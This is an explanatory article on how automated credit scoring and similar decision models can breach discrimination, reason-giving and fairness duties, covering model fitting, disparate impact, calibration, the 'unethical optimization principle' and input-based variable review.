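# Detecting violations of regulation and ethical principle in automated credit scoring and similar decision models

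## Automated credit decisions and the rules they can break

Automated credit scoring uses a statistical formula to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan, and to decide from that estimate whether to lend, how much and at what price. American lenders have relied on such formulas for decades. Insurers, employers and public agencies use similar models to set premiums, screen job candidates or select benefit claims for inspection. A computer derives the formula by searching records of past cases for whatever predicts best or earns the most. The resulting decisions can break a discrimination law even if no one wrote a rule about race or sex into the formula, and a clerk who read the refusals one at a time might notice nothing wrong.

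### From application to price

Take a woman who applies for a loan of $10,000. The lender fetches her file from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of borrowing and repayment. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), a guide that the American non-profit drafted with a working group of banks including Citibank and JPMorgan Chase, lists the inputs that most models take from such a file: whether she has paid on time, how much of her available credit she uses, how long she has had credit, what kinds of account she holds and how many new ones she has applied for and opened lately. The scoring model is the formula that turns these inputs into a number. Suppose it is this one, with made-up weights:

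z = −4.0 + 1.0 × (late payments in the past two years) + 1.5 × (share of her credit limit in use) − 0.1 × (years of credit history)

chance of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant has one late payment, uses 70% of her credit limit and has four years of credit history. Her log-odds of default, z, are −2.35, which gives an estimated 8.7% chance of default. Without the late payment, it would be 3.4%.

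Lenders usually restate the chance of default as a score. FICO and VantageScore, two of the most widely used general scores in the United States, run from 300 to 850, with higher numbers for lower risk. These scores mainly rank borrowers by risk. Borrowers with the same score default more often in a recession than in a good year. FinRegLab gives this as one reason lenders move their cut-offs, the scores at which the decision changes from refusal to approval.

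The lender chooses the cut-off separately from the formula, as a business decision. Suppose a lender earns $600 on a loan that is repaid and loses $5,400 on a default. If p is the chance of default, the lender breaks even where 600 × (1 − p) = 5,400 × p, which gives p = 10%. With that cut-off, the applicant gets her loan. A more cautious lender with a 5% cut-off refuses her, using the same file and formula. A lender can also set two thresholds. In FinRegLab's example, the lender approves everyone who scores 700 or above, refuses everyone below 600 and looks more closely at those in between.

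The score then helps set the terms of credit. A borrower with a score of 760 might pay 6% on a mortgage while one with 660 pays 6.7%, and a card limit might be $10,000 for a high scorer and $1,000 for a low one (the figures are again FinRegLab's). So a lender can approve two groups at the same rate and still give one of them worse terms. Staff may also override the score, and fixed rules, such as one against recent bankrupts, may reject an applicant before the model runs. Testing the formula alone can therefore miss part of how the lender treats applicants.

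### How past loans become a formula

Developers do not choose the weights by hand. They gather past loans, mark which ones ended in default, pick an objective (the quantity to maximise) and let a fitting procedure search for the weights that do best on it. Logistic regression, the method behind the formula above, ordinarily maximises this sum over past borrowers:

Σ [ y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p) ]

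Here y is 1 for a borrower who defaulted and 0 for one who repaid, and p is the chance of default that the formula produced. The more confident a wrong prediction is, the more it lowers the sum. No term in the sum represents a legal duty. Each borrower counts once, so a group that supplies 80% of the records has four times as much influence on the weights as a group that supplies 20%. FinRegLab warns that larger segments can dominate a model in this way and leave it less accurate for smaller ones.

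A more serious flaw in the records is that they show repayment only for people the lender approved, whom its earlier rules had already selected for low risk. If a loan officer wrongly turned away a good borrower ten years ago, the data contains no repaid loan for that person, so fitting a model to the data cannot correct the mistake. Developers try to fill this gap with reject inference, a family of techniques for estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. The estimates concern loans that were never made, and FinRegLab calls the techniques complex to deploy.

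Lenders have traditionally presented a logistic model as a scorecard, a table that assigns points to each band of each input and that a loan officer or examiner can read line by line. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), the method became the industry default in the 1990s, and nothing has displaced it in regulated retail lending since.

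The main alternative to logistic regression is the gradient-boosted tree model, of which XGBoost is a popular version. The procedure first builds a small decision tree, a series of if-then splits such as whether the applicant went bankrupt in the past five years. It then builds another tree to correct the first one's errors and repeats this step, sometimes thousands of times, before adding up the trees' predictions. The result can capture relationships that a simple scorecard misses. For instance, a missed payment on a card that the customer hardly ever uses may signal much less trouble than one on a card in frequent use. With logistic regression, a developer has to think of such a distinction and build it in, typically by fitting separate scorecards to fewer than a dozen segments of applicants, whereas the tree procedure may try hundreds of variations automatically. But it produces no table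 of points to show a regulator, so an examiner has to work out indirectly what a given input does.

What does the complexity buy? Researchers usually answer with the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The answers differ widely:

- *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.92 for gradient boosting against 0.77 for logistic regression. Of the borrowers whom the logistic model flagged as defaulters, only 22% defaulted, against 80% for boosting.
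- A 2015 benchmark of 41 methods by Lessmann and colleagues, which *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* cites, found gains of 3 to 5 points (0.03 to 0.05) for ensembles, models that combine many smaller ones.
- In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) the gap nearly closes, at 0.8940 for XGBoost and 0.8902 for a standard logistic regression. A logistic regression that took in each borrower's behaviour as a curve over time reached 0.8996, statistically level with XGBoost.

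An opaque model's predictive advantage over a logistic model probably depends in large part on the data set and on how much work went into the logistic model's inputs. A lender that defends an opaque model by claiming it predicts better would therefore have to show the gain on its own applicants.

According to FinRegLab, a bank's underwriting model stays fixed in use until developers refit it and decide to deploy the new version. This gives anyone who checks the model a stable version to test.

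### Ten thousand applicants

Discrimination law restricts decisions based on certain characteristics, called protected traits. The main American statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, covers race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, marital status, age and the receipt of public assistance. A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 applications in a year from two groups that differ in such a trait, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. It approves 4,800 applicants from group A (60%) and 840 from group B (42%).

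The adverse impact ratio, one group's approval rate divided by the other's, is 42/60, or 0.70. Had the lender approved group B at group A's rate, 360 more of its members would have had loans. Chance is not a serious explanation with numbers this large, since the gap comes to more than 14 standard errors. Beyond that the totals establish surprisingly little. Suppose that debt were the only thing that mattered to the lender:

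| Applicants | Group A | Approved | Group B | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 5,600 | 4,200 (75%) | 680 | 510 (75%) |
| High debt | 2,400 | 600 (25%) | 1,320 | 330 (25%) |
| All | 8,000 | 4,800 (60%) | 2,000 | 840 (42%) |

Within each level of debt, the two groups have the same outcomes, and the whole gap arises because more people in group B carry high debt. But a lender could produce the same overall gap by deducting points from everyone in group B, or by using a model that contains a proxy, which is an input or combination of inputs that carries information about the protected trait. The usual example is postcode in a city where the groups live in different areas.

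Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination here. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. As FinRegLab describes American practice, it does not require ill will, and it also covers the use of close proxies for the trait. The lender that docks points falls into this category, and the lender with the postcode may. Disparate impact means harm to a protected group from a neutral rule that lacks sufficient justification. European law has a similar concept, "indirect discrimination". The lender in the table would have to answer for disparate impact. That case would turn on whether debt, measured in this way, really predicts default and whether another model could have served the lender about as well with a smaller gap, neither of which can be answered from the approval figures.

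They also don't show whether the model was right about the people it scored. Checking that requires measuring calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed default rates. Suppose the lender had lent to all 10,000 people and the model had predicted an average default rate of 10% in each group. If 1,000 people then defaulted, the model would look perfectly calibrated overall. But if those 1,000 were 880 people in group A (11%) and 120 in group B (6%), the model overstated group B's risk by four percentage points, and the lender refused some of its members because of that error. A good AUC would not rule this out, because AUC measures only the order of the predictions and would stay the same if every predicted chance of default were halved. *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026) notes a growing emphasis on calibration because good ranking does not by itself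 give reliable probabilities. In practice, the lender cannot observe default rates for all 10,000 people, because it lent to only 5,640 and does not know how the other 4,360 would have repaid.

### Duties and principles

A lender breaches the duty not to discriminate if, for example, it gives a married woman a lower credit limit than an unmarried woman with an otherwise identical file. In the European Union, Article 6 of the new consumer credit directive sets out this duty but permits different conditions of access that a lender can justify "by objective criteria" (LawPlayer, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 6*). In the United States, how far the duty extends beyond disparate treatment is in dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, removed disparate impact from them with effect from 21 July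 2026, but the courts may or may not agree with that change (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026).

A lender that refuses credit must also give reasons, and the American rules are detailed. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a trade body's guide, quotes the provision that telling an applicant she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to be factors the lender actually scored and to include every principal one. Under a method given in the commentary, the lender compares the applicant on each factor with the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and reports the factors where she falls furthest short.

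The lender that stops at 5% refuses the woman with the 8.7% risk. Applicants who just pass might have, on average, 0.6 late payments, 60% of their limit in use and four and a half years of history. Under the formula, her late payment would then count against her by 0.4 more than theirs do, her card use by 0.15 more and her shorter history by 0.05 more. The letter should name late payments first. If it names only the length of her credit history, the lender has breached the duty, even though the refusal may have been sound.

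A boosted-tree model doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so lenders estimate each factor's share of the prediction with secondary tools such as SHAP, which averages what an input adds to the prediction over all combinations with the other inputs. FinRegLab lists several weaknesses of SHAP. Some versions assume that the inputs are uncorrelated, but inputs in credit files are correlated. Exact calculation also takes so long that lenders often use samples instead, which can make the estimates noisy. Because of these weaknesses, two careful lenders could send the same applicant different reasons for a decision.

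The duty to allow human intervention is mainly European. Under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive (CCD II), applicants assessed by automated means can ask the lender for an explanation, give their own view and request a review. National rules under the directive apply from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023). A lender that only reruns the same file through the same model would presumably not meet this duty.

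Finally, lenders have duties to test and keep records. The directive's text, from the Council of the EU, requires lenders to document their procedures for assessing applicants, so a lender that cannot produce them is in breach regardless of the decisions it made. The American counterpart, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026 version), describes how banks should validate and monitor their models but expressly sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors may still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

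Ethical principles, such as fairness, also apply to some conduct that no rule covers. FinRegLab cites an estimate that about 12.5% of American adults had too thin a credit record in 2020 for the most common models to score them. People on low incomes are over-represented in this group, but a low income is not a protected trait under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that rejects poor people with thin credit records, when a little more data would show many of them to be reliable, may therefore treat them unfairly without discriminating on any ground the Act lists.

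Another principle is that a lender should not exploit people's weaknesses. FinRegLab's inventory of consumer credit models includes some that select customers for higher credit limits based on their spending habits and credit risk. If such a model were designed to maximize interest income, it might well select people who spend up to every new limit and then pay interest on the balance for years. A model that predicts default would rate these people as good customers because they do repay. European law has made part of this principle a duty. Under the directive, lenders must assess applicants "in the interest of the consumer" and reassess borrowers before any significant increase in the amount of credit.

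The principle of openness also demands more than the American duty to give reasons. Under the CFPB commentary, a notice may simply cite "length of residence", and the lender "need not describe how or why" that factor counted against the applicant. She learns which factor hurt her but not how much it would have to change. The European directive requires a comprehensible explanation that includes the logic of the automated processing. Whether leaving out such an explanation breaks a rule or only a principle therefore depends on where the applicant lives.

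### A case, a pattern or a fault in the process

Anyone looking for breaches of these duties and principles may find three different things that are easily confused. One is an error in a single case. Suppose one of the 1,160 refused applicants in group B had somebody else's unpaid debt in her file. The lender can correct the error and approve her, which raises group B's approval rate from 42% to 42.05%.

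The gap between 60% and 42% is a pattern across cases. If wrong files were not its cause, correcting every one of them would not remove it, and there is no list of the 360 people who would have had loans at equal rates. A reviewer could find a defensible reason for each of the 1,160 refusals and still not know why group B does worse. Conversely, a lender with identical approval rates in both groups may have refused a particular woman because of her sex, which would not be visible in the totals.

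A fault in the process is a defect in how the lender built, tested or supervised the model, and it may exist before anyone is harmed. Suppose the lender's validators, the staff who check models that others have built, computed calibration for all borrowers together and never for group B alone. The model might happen to be accurate for group B, or it might be four points out, as in the example above, and nobody at the lender would know. Faults of this kind often leave little evidence for an outsider to find. FinRegLab observes that lenders tend to document the inputs to a traditional model well but generally do not document the inputs they left out, and that they seldom evaluate more than a handful of alternatives thoroughly.

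## The view that a search for profit favours violations

A lender chooses its scoring model by searching many candidates for the one that does best on its objective. On one view, this search is itself a reason to expect violations. If breaking a rule is profitable and the objective counts only profit, candidates that break the rule will tend to rank highest, even if they are rare and nobody at the firm wants them. *An unethical optimization principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2020) puts this view in mathematical form. Its principle is that a system that maximises risk-adjusted return (profit after an allowance for the risk taken to earn it) will, under mild conditions, pick an unethical strategy disproportionately often unless its objective adequately accounts for that danger. Robert MacKay, a mathematician at the University of Warwick and one of the paper's four authors, said in Axios'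 *Rooting out AI bias* (2020) that if something people will perceive as unethical brings an advantage, "it is quite likely the machine learning is going to find it".

### Two drivers named Smith

The authors take their example from British car insurance. In January 2018 the tabloid *The Sun* reported that several insurers quoted more for a driver called Mohammed Smith than for one called John Smith when all other details were the same. It had collected 60 quotes across ten cities, according to *Car insurance more expensive for ‘Mohammed’ than for ‘John’* (2018), a summary by the campaign group MEND. In Cardiff, Marks & Spencer quoted £3,182 for Mohammed Smith and £2,949 for John Smith, a difference of 8%. The most widely repeated gap, £919 at Admiral in Leicester, was between quotes for John Smith and Mohammed Ali, so the surname differed too.

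In the terms of the paper, a strategy is a rule that turns everything the insurer knows about a driver into a quote. The search compares a great many such rules. Some of them use the driver's name in a way that discriminates by race or sex, and the authors colour these red, along with any other unethical rules. The rest are green. For any strategy s, they write

T(s) = A(s) − C(s) + Q(s)

A is the apparent return, which the search maximises. C is the expected cost of a later penalty, such as a fine, compensation or a boycott, and is positive for red strategies and zero for green ones. Q is an error term for all other inaccuracies in the forecast. T is what the firm actually earns.

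Suppose a rule that ignores names has an apparent return of £50 per policy, and one that uses them has an apparent return of £54. The second rule also carries a 1% chance of a penalty of £600 per policy, so C is £6 and, if there is no other error, the rule's true return is £48. The search picks the second rule because the £6 is not in the data.

Nobody has proved that the insurers priced by name. M&S Bank replied that it had given identical quotes wherever the two customers' details were identical, as Buaras reports in *Insurers accused of charging more to motorists called Mohammed*. Admiral's chief executive pointed to anti-fraud software designed to spot details that are "implausibly changed", according to Insurance Times' *Investigation by The Sun finds Hotmail users pay higher premiums than Gmail*. This is a problem for the test, because a journalist who enters the same car and address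 under two names behaves much as a fraudster might. A BBC radio programme then ran its own comparison, varying its internet and home addresses, and found "Muhammad Khan" paying £140 to £280 more on average than a white producer. The gap remained in most of the variations (Insurance News' *Ethnic minorities ‘quoted more for UK car cover’*).

The British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), asked the major motor insurers how they knew that their prices did not discriminate unlawfully, and found no sign of illegal discrimination in their answers. FCA staff Barakov, Barrett and colleagues later analysed 6.1 million policies in *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*. They found that expected claims and a few other factors accounted for most of the higher premiums in areas with more residents from ethnic minorities. In Luton, £28 of an average premium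 of £627 remained unexplained. But because they compared neighbourhoods, they would have been unlikely to notice an insurer that charged two drivers in the same street differently because of their names.

The regulator's evidence supports the premise of the principle more than it supports the example. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Pricing practices in the retail general insurance sector* (2018), which reviewed 18 home insurance firms, reports that many set prices mainly to meet their business plans and financial targets, with little or no explicit thought for the effect on customers. The review found no direct discrimination, but it did find firms using bought-in data that might relate to race or ethnicity. Some of them had not checked the data themselves because they relied on the supplier to obey the law. A search that used such data to meet financial targets could produce a red strategy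 without anyone at the firm noticing.

### Why a hidden penalty looks like an advantage

Beale and colleagues begin their argument that red strategies look better than green ones by rearranging the equation as A = (T − Q) + C. If T − Q has the same distribution among red strategies as among green ones, the average apparent return of the red strategies must be higher by exactly the average penalty. Penalties also vary among red strategies, so red returns will usually be more spread out. They write Δ for the difference in averages and 1 + γ for the ratio of the red spread to the green spread.

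The assumption that T − Q matches across the two groups is odd. If Parliament doubled the fine for quoting by name, only T would fall, while the insurer's records of past customers and A would stay the same. T − Q therefore cannot match across the two groups both before and after the change, and a firm has no particular reason to think it matches now. Read literally, the derivation also implies that the practices with the heaviest penalties look the most profitable, which may be true but does not follow from anything about the penalties.

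The rest of the mathematics requires only a positive Δ or γ, however, and there is a simpler reason to expect one. As Beale and colleagues remark in passing, someone could presumably tweak any ethical strategy slightly to make it more profitable but unethical. A lender that allows itself to use a proxy has more information than one that does not. The principle concerns profitable violations, though, and some violations lose money. A bank that refuses creditworthy women out of prejudice gives up the interest they would have paid, so a search for profit would tend to drop that rule.

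To measure how strongly the search favours them, the authors compare two probabilities. The first is η, the share of all available strategies that are red. The second is pU, the chance that the strategy with the highest apparent return is red. The unethical odds ratio, written as a capital upsilon, is

Υ = [pU / (1 − pU)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)]

If Υ is 1, the search is no more likely to pick a red strategy than a random draw. If Υ is 10, the chance that the search picks a red strategy is about 35% when 5% of strategies are red, and about 9% when 1% are red.

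The baseline is a strategy picked at random, but no firm sets its prices that way, and managers look for profit too. The misconduct penalties on Western banks that the paper cites, $276 billion in all, including $62 billion over payment protection insurance, arose too early for any AI to have been involved. In Dunning's *New mathematical principle used to prevent AI from making unethical decisions*, Heather Battey, another co-author of the paper, is careful to make the comparison with a less sophisticated system that picks arbitrarily. Υ therefore does not measure whether a computer breaks more rules than an ambitious pricing manager would, although the computer can try more strategies.

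### Why the tail of returns decides the result

The search keeps only the strategy with the highest apparent return, so the result depends on how red and green strategies compare in the extreme upper tail of apparent returns. Suppose there are 10,000 strategies, 1,000 of them red, with Δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.2.

Suppose first that returns follow a normal distribution, and that green returns have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One green strategy in 9,000 exceeds 3.69, so the best of the 9,000 will probably be near that value. The best of 1,000 red strategies would be near 3.09 without any advantage. With the advantage, it would be near 0.5 + 1.2 × 3.09 = 4.21, so the best strategy overall is usually red.

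Now suppose that returns follow a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom (t4), a bell curve with far more extreme values than the normal distribution. The best green return is then about 12.7, while the best red return is about 9.1, up from about 7.17 without red's advantage. There are nine times as many green strategies, and with this distribution their greater number raises the best return more than red's modest advantage does.

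The same contrast appears in the limit, as the number of strategies grows. For a normal distribution, the chance that a red strategy exceeds some high level, divided by the chance that a green one does, grows without bound as the level rises. So any positive Δ or γ, however small, eventually pushes pU to 1. A Pareto distribution, the standard model of a fat tail, behaves differently. There, a green return exceeds x with probability x^(−ν), where a smaller ν means a fatter tail. A red return exceeds x with probability

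[(x − Δ) / (1 + γ)]^(−ν) ≈ (1 + γ)^ν × x^(−ν) for large x

The shift Δ stops mattering, and each red strategy is (1 + γ)^ν times as likely as a green one to reach the heights where the search finds its winner. Hence Υ tends to (1 + γ)^ν, and

pU → η(1 + γ)^ν / [1 − η + η(1 + γ)^ν]

The t distribution has the same kind of tail, with ν as its degrees of freedom. With ν = 4 and γ = 0.2, Υ tends to 2.07, so for η = 10% the limit of pU is 18.7% (the paper prints "≈ 0.15", apparently a slip). With a thinner tail and a larger spread, ν = 7 and γ = 0.5, Υ tends to about 17. Exponential and log-normal returns fall in between. Red wins in the limit if its returns are more spread out, but a higher average alone does not guarantee this.

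The authors checked these results by simulation. For each setting they generated 10,000 sets of 10,000 strategies, made 10% of each set red, and recorded how often the winner was red. They also looked at the 200 best strategies in each set, which an inspector could examine in practice. With Δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, they found:

| Distribution of returns | Winner is red (pU) | Red share of the top 200 | pU as estimated from the top 200 | Power to detect a red–green difference |
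|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.8% | 38.6% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| t, 12 degrees of freedom | 50.1% | 32.1% | 58.4% | 33.0% |
| t, 4 degrees of freedom | 20.7% | 22.8% | 24.3% | 5.1% |

So the same advantage makes a violation nearly certain under one distribution of returns and about twice as likely as chance under another. A firm cannot tell which case applies to it without examining the distribution of its own returns.

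Even when pU tends to 1, it can do so very slowly. If returns are normal and red strategies have a higher average return (Δ = 0.5) but no extra spread, pU is only 41.4% with 10,000 strategies. A rough calculation on the same assumptions puts it near 80% with a trillion. The abstract's statement that pU tends to unity unless returns are fat-tailed is true in the limit, but pU may be well below 1 in a real search.

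### Inspecting the top of the ranking

If violations collect near the top of the ranking, that is where inspectors should look. Beale and colleagues propose a procedure that a lender could follow like this:

1. Draw a large sample of the strategies that the search could produce, say 10,000 candidate models, and compute the apparent return of each.
2. Rank them and keep the k best, say 200.
3. Have people examine these 200 closely and mark each one red or green. Call the red share p̂.
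4. Use the returns of the whole sample to judge how fat the tail is, and a second, smaller set of inspected strategies to estimate Δ and γ. Together these give Υ.
5. Estimate the share of red strategies in the whole space as η̂ = p̂ / [(1 − p̂)Υ + p̂].
6. Work out what the red strategies have in common, and change the search so that it rejects them in future.

The ranking does help inspectors find red strategies. With normal returns, they would find about 77 among the top 200, compared with about 20 in a random 200. Even with t4 returns, they would find about 46. The authors consider this use more valuable than estimating η, because it removes the red strategies that the firm is most likely to adopt and gives compliance staff a sense of where problems arise.

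The procedure's numerical estimates are less reliable. In the normal case, only 38.6% of the top 200 are red although the winner is red 86.8% of the time, because the red advantage is much weaker at rank 200 than at rank 1. An inspector who used the red share of the top 200 to estimate the risk of adopting a violation would get less than half the true value. The authors therefore fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a curve for extreme values, to the red and the green returns in the top 200 and calculate pU from the two curves. The resulting estimates average 90.3%, which is close to the true value, but the authors report that single estimates can vary a great deal.

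The formula in step 5 has the same mismatch, and it is badly wrong where the search is most dangerous. In the normal case, Υ for the winner is about 59. With that value and the 38.6%, the formula estimates the share of red strategies at about 1%, when the true figure is 10%. With t4 returns, it gives about 11%, which is nearly right.

Power is the chance that a statistical test on the top 200 detects that red and green returns differ. It falls from about 90% with normal returns to 5% with t4 returns, the same rate at which the test would report a difference if none existed. There is less to detect in the t4 case, but a pU of 20.7% is still double the share of red strategies in the space, and a firm that ran this test would almost always conclude that its search had no bias towards red strategies. The authors warn against placing much faith in the precision of such estimates.

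A deeper problem is that step 3 requires people to recognise a violation when they see one. This is easy for the Smith quotes, where an inspector can enter both names and compare the prices. For a boosted-tree model that approves 60% of one group and 42% of another, an inspector would have to work through most of a disparate impact case, then do the same for the other 199 models. If inspectors caught 60% of the red strategies in the normal example and wrongly marked 5% of the green ones, they would report a red share of 26%. They would probably miss the same few subtle kinds of violation each time, so those kinds would never reach step 6.

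An inspector who can recognise violations could also examine only the model that the firm intends to use. The reason to examine 199 others is that, if the inspector rejects that model, the runner-up may well be red too, perhaps for the same reason.

### From random draws to a fitted scoring model

The simulations draw every strategy independently, whereas a lender fitting a logistic regression uses a procedure that moves step by step towards the one set of weights that maximises the objective. Slightly different weights give almost the same predictions. Developers often add regularisation, a penalty on large weights, which shrinks the weights on inputs that contribute little. The objective usually measures predictive accuracy and has no term for profit.

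The accuracy objective weakens the argument's link with money but leaves its mechanism in place. Suppose that members of group B have smaller savings than members of group A with the same recorded debt, and default more often as a result. Savings do not appear in a credit file, so postcode improves the predictions because it is a partial proxy for group membership, and the fitting procedure will give it weight every time. A smooth search can therefore favour a violation more reliably than a random search can. But if postcode adds nothing once the other inputs are in the model, its weight will be near zero, and regularisation pushes it closer still. Which of these happens depends on the data, so a lender cannot use the principle to predict it.

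The paper shows that if returns have an upper limit, any red advantage eventually prevails, but this result depends on the assumption that red strategies have a higher limit than green ones. Accuracy also has an upper limit, but breaking the rules cannot raise it, because no model can do better than predicting every default correctly.

Random draws better describe a later stage, when developers compare finished candidates that differ in their inputs, settings or training data and keep the best one. The search favours violations more when they compare more candidates. With ten candidates, one of them red, and the same normal returns and advantages as before, the winner is red about 23% of the time, compared with 86.8% for 10,000. FinRegLab observed that lenders seldom evaluate more than a handful of alternatives thoroughly, which puts them closer to the 23% case. Using a tool that generates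 and scores thousands of models would move them towards 86.8%.

The paper partly addresses the question of independence. If neighbouring strategies have similar returns, 10,000 strategies count as fewer than 10,000 independent draws. To work out how many, the paper uses χ, the chance that one strategy's return is extreme given that its neighbour's is. A pair counts as one strategy if χ is 1 and as two if χ is 0.

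In the preprint of *An Unethical Optimization Principle*, Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019) estimated the number of independent strategies in an artificial example. They placed independent normal returns at the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, joined them with straight lines and read off values at steps of 0.1. Extreme returns ceased to be related at a distance of about 1, and points at least 2 apart could count as independent, so the roughly 10,000 points amount to between 500 and 1,000 independent strategies. They are fairly hopeful about doing the same in practice, because the software defines the space of strategies and a firm can therefore study it.

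A scoring model is a harder case than a line because it may have dozens of weights or thousands of trees, and there is no obvious way to measure how far apart two models are. Violations also cluster, since every model that relies heavily on the same postcode data may be red for the same reason. A thousand red models could then amount to only one or two independent chances of winning. The authors acknowledge that calculating pU in this setting would require specifying both how returns vary together and where the red regions lie, and a lender that already knew where they lay would have little need for the method.

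Both versions of the paper rest on derivations and simulated returns, and neither tests a real insurer's or lender's models. Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton, quoted in EPFL's *Ethics and AI* when the paper came out, called it "a really important paper" because it shows that firms cannot rely on a system to act ethically merely because its objective seems neutral. The mathematics supports that conclusion for profitable violations, but it gives much weaker support to any particular estimate of how often a lender's search will end in one.

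### A penalty is a poor measure of wrong

Beale and colleagues define "unethical" in economic terms. A strategy is red if customers, regulators or others might impose a penalty once they understand what the firm did. This definition gives C a value in pounds, as the equation requires. Under it, a violation that nobody will ever discover is green. A lender's refusal to consider poor people with thin credit records is also green if no law forbids it and no one organises a boycott, whereas a lawful and defensible policy that enrages the public is red.

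The definition also affects the remedy. The authors write that a firm would ideally measure how ethical each strategy is and adjust its objective accordingly. If the measure is the expected penalty, the firm now maximises A − C, and it will still choose a violation if the penalty is small enough. In the earlier example, the rule that uses names had an apparent return of £54, against £50 for the rule that ignores them. If the expected penalty falls from £6 to £3, the rule that uses names returns £51 after the penalty, and the corrected search still chooses it. The authors also suggest that the search should reject unethical outcomes outright. This avoids the problem, but someone must write down beforehand what counts as unethical, and people disagree about that even for common practices such as charging more to customers who are unlikely to shop around.

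Penalties depend on enforcement, so a model's colour can change while the model stays the same. When the CFPB took disparate impact out of its rules in July 2026, the expected penalty for some American scoring models presumably fell. If it fell to zero for any of them, that model went from red to green with no change in its decisions.

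## The view that clean inputs make a compliant model

A model optimized for accuracy or profit can rely on a proxy for a protected trait only if the data contain one, so a lender might hope to prevent violations by controlling the data. On this view, a scoring model complies with the law if it never receives a protected trait, uses only variables with a clear link to repayment, and predicts well.

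American law has long encouraged this view. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which Sandy, Chance and colleagues (2025) recount in *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions*, the Supreme Court examined particular hiring criteria, including a high-school diploma. It held that if such a criterion had a disparate impact, the employer had to justify it by business necessity. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, similarly describe traditional lending review as checking a small set of inputs for any that stand in for a protected trait and have too little causal effect on repayment or default.

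### The case for checking inputs

A lender that uses a model can leave race out of the data and keep a record of having done so, whereas a loan officer who has met an applicant cannot prove that her race played no part in his decision. Gillis (2022), a critic of the view, grants this advantage in *The Input Fallacy*. When race is left out, two applicants whose files differ only in race must get the same score.

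If the remaining inputs are things like late payments and debt, and the predictions are accurate, applicants who pose equal risks get equal scores. Approval rates may still differ between groups, but defenders would say this reflects differences in risk that the lender did not create. If lenders must treat unequal risks alike, one group of borrowers may also end up subsidising another. Gillis, a law professor at Columbia, accepts that this can happen when lenders are banned from using a trait that predicts default.

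A compliance officer can read a model's list of inputs before the lender scores anyone, but can compare actual approvals only after the lender has turned people away. Reading the list also doesn't require knowing applicants' race, which American law generally forbids lenders to collect outside mortgage lending.

Some lawyers and economists think the alternatives are also legally weaker. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, argue that policies focused on outputs may encourage illegitimate discrimination or call for corrections that are unlikely to be lawful. In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed a rule that reflected the input view. It would have let a lender answer a disparate impact claim by showing that its model did not rely on "substitutes or close proxies" for protected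 traits. The department dropped the provision from the final rule in 2020. Since the CFPB removed disparate impact from its own rules in July 2026, protected traits and their close proxies have made up a larger part of American lenders' legal concerns.

### How a variable review works

Reviewers first delete the protected traits. They can then sort the remaining variables into green ones, which are included, red ones, which are excluded, and yellow ones, which need a reason to be included. Late payments and debt relative to income would be green. Postcode and language preference would be yellow or red. *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models*, the online lending company Upstart's account of its own practice, gives language preference as a possible close proxy for national origin. The number of times an applicant has moved house would be yellow. Sandy and colleagues cite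 it as a variable that may predict default but lacks a clear business purpose.

Reviewers can measure how strongly each variable on the yellow list correlates with a protected trait. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, an American bank regulator, has warned of a factor "so highly correlated with a prohibited basis that it serves as a proxy". The warning gives no threshold, so the lender has to choose one. If a yes/no variable is true of 70% of one group and 30% of another group of equal size, its correlation with group membership is 0.4, and a lender that rejects only variables above 0.5 would keep it. The lender usually does not know its applicants' race, so it has to run this test on estimates of race, based for example on the racial make-up of each postcode.

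Correlation alone makes a poor test, because Upstart is right that traditional credit scores also correlate with demographic traits. Bartlett and colleagues propose a more discriminating one, the Input Accountability Test:

1. Split the variable statistically into a part that tracks the target, such as default, and a remainder.
2. Check whether the remainder correlates with the protected trait.
3. If it does, exclude the variable.

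This test is stricter than it sounds. Among borrowers who all repaid, men may still earn more than women on average. The part of income that repayment doesn't explain then correlates with sex, so income fails the test, although few people would call it illegitimate for a lender to ask about income. Gillis points out that the test can exclude even a variable that belongs to the accepted economic model of repayment.

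She also doubts that anyone knows that model well enough to say which variables are plainly linked to repayment. Wealth surely matters, but lenders rarely observe it and have to infer it. Research on small loans in poor countries suggests that borrowers default less when they repay in public. A reviewer working from a standard list of debt, income and expenses would never think of that.

Variable review does catch obvious cases, such as a postcode or a marital status field left in the data by mistake. Reviewers can also question strange inputs from newer data sources. *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting* (2024) cites research linking missed repayments to purchases of cigarettes or processed meat, and to words such as "please" and "promise" in a loan application. A reviewer who finds "promise" among the inputs can ask which applicants tend to write it. Such a review would have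 helped the home insurers that the Financial Conduct Authority found using bought-in data without checking it for links to ethnicity.

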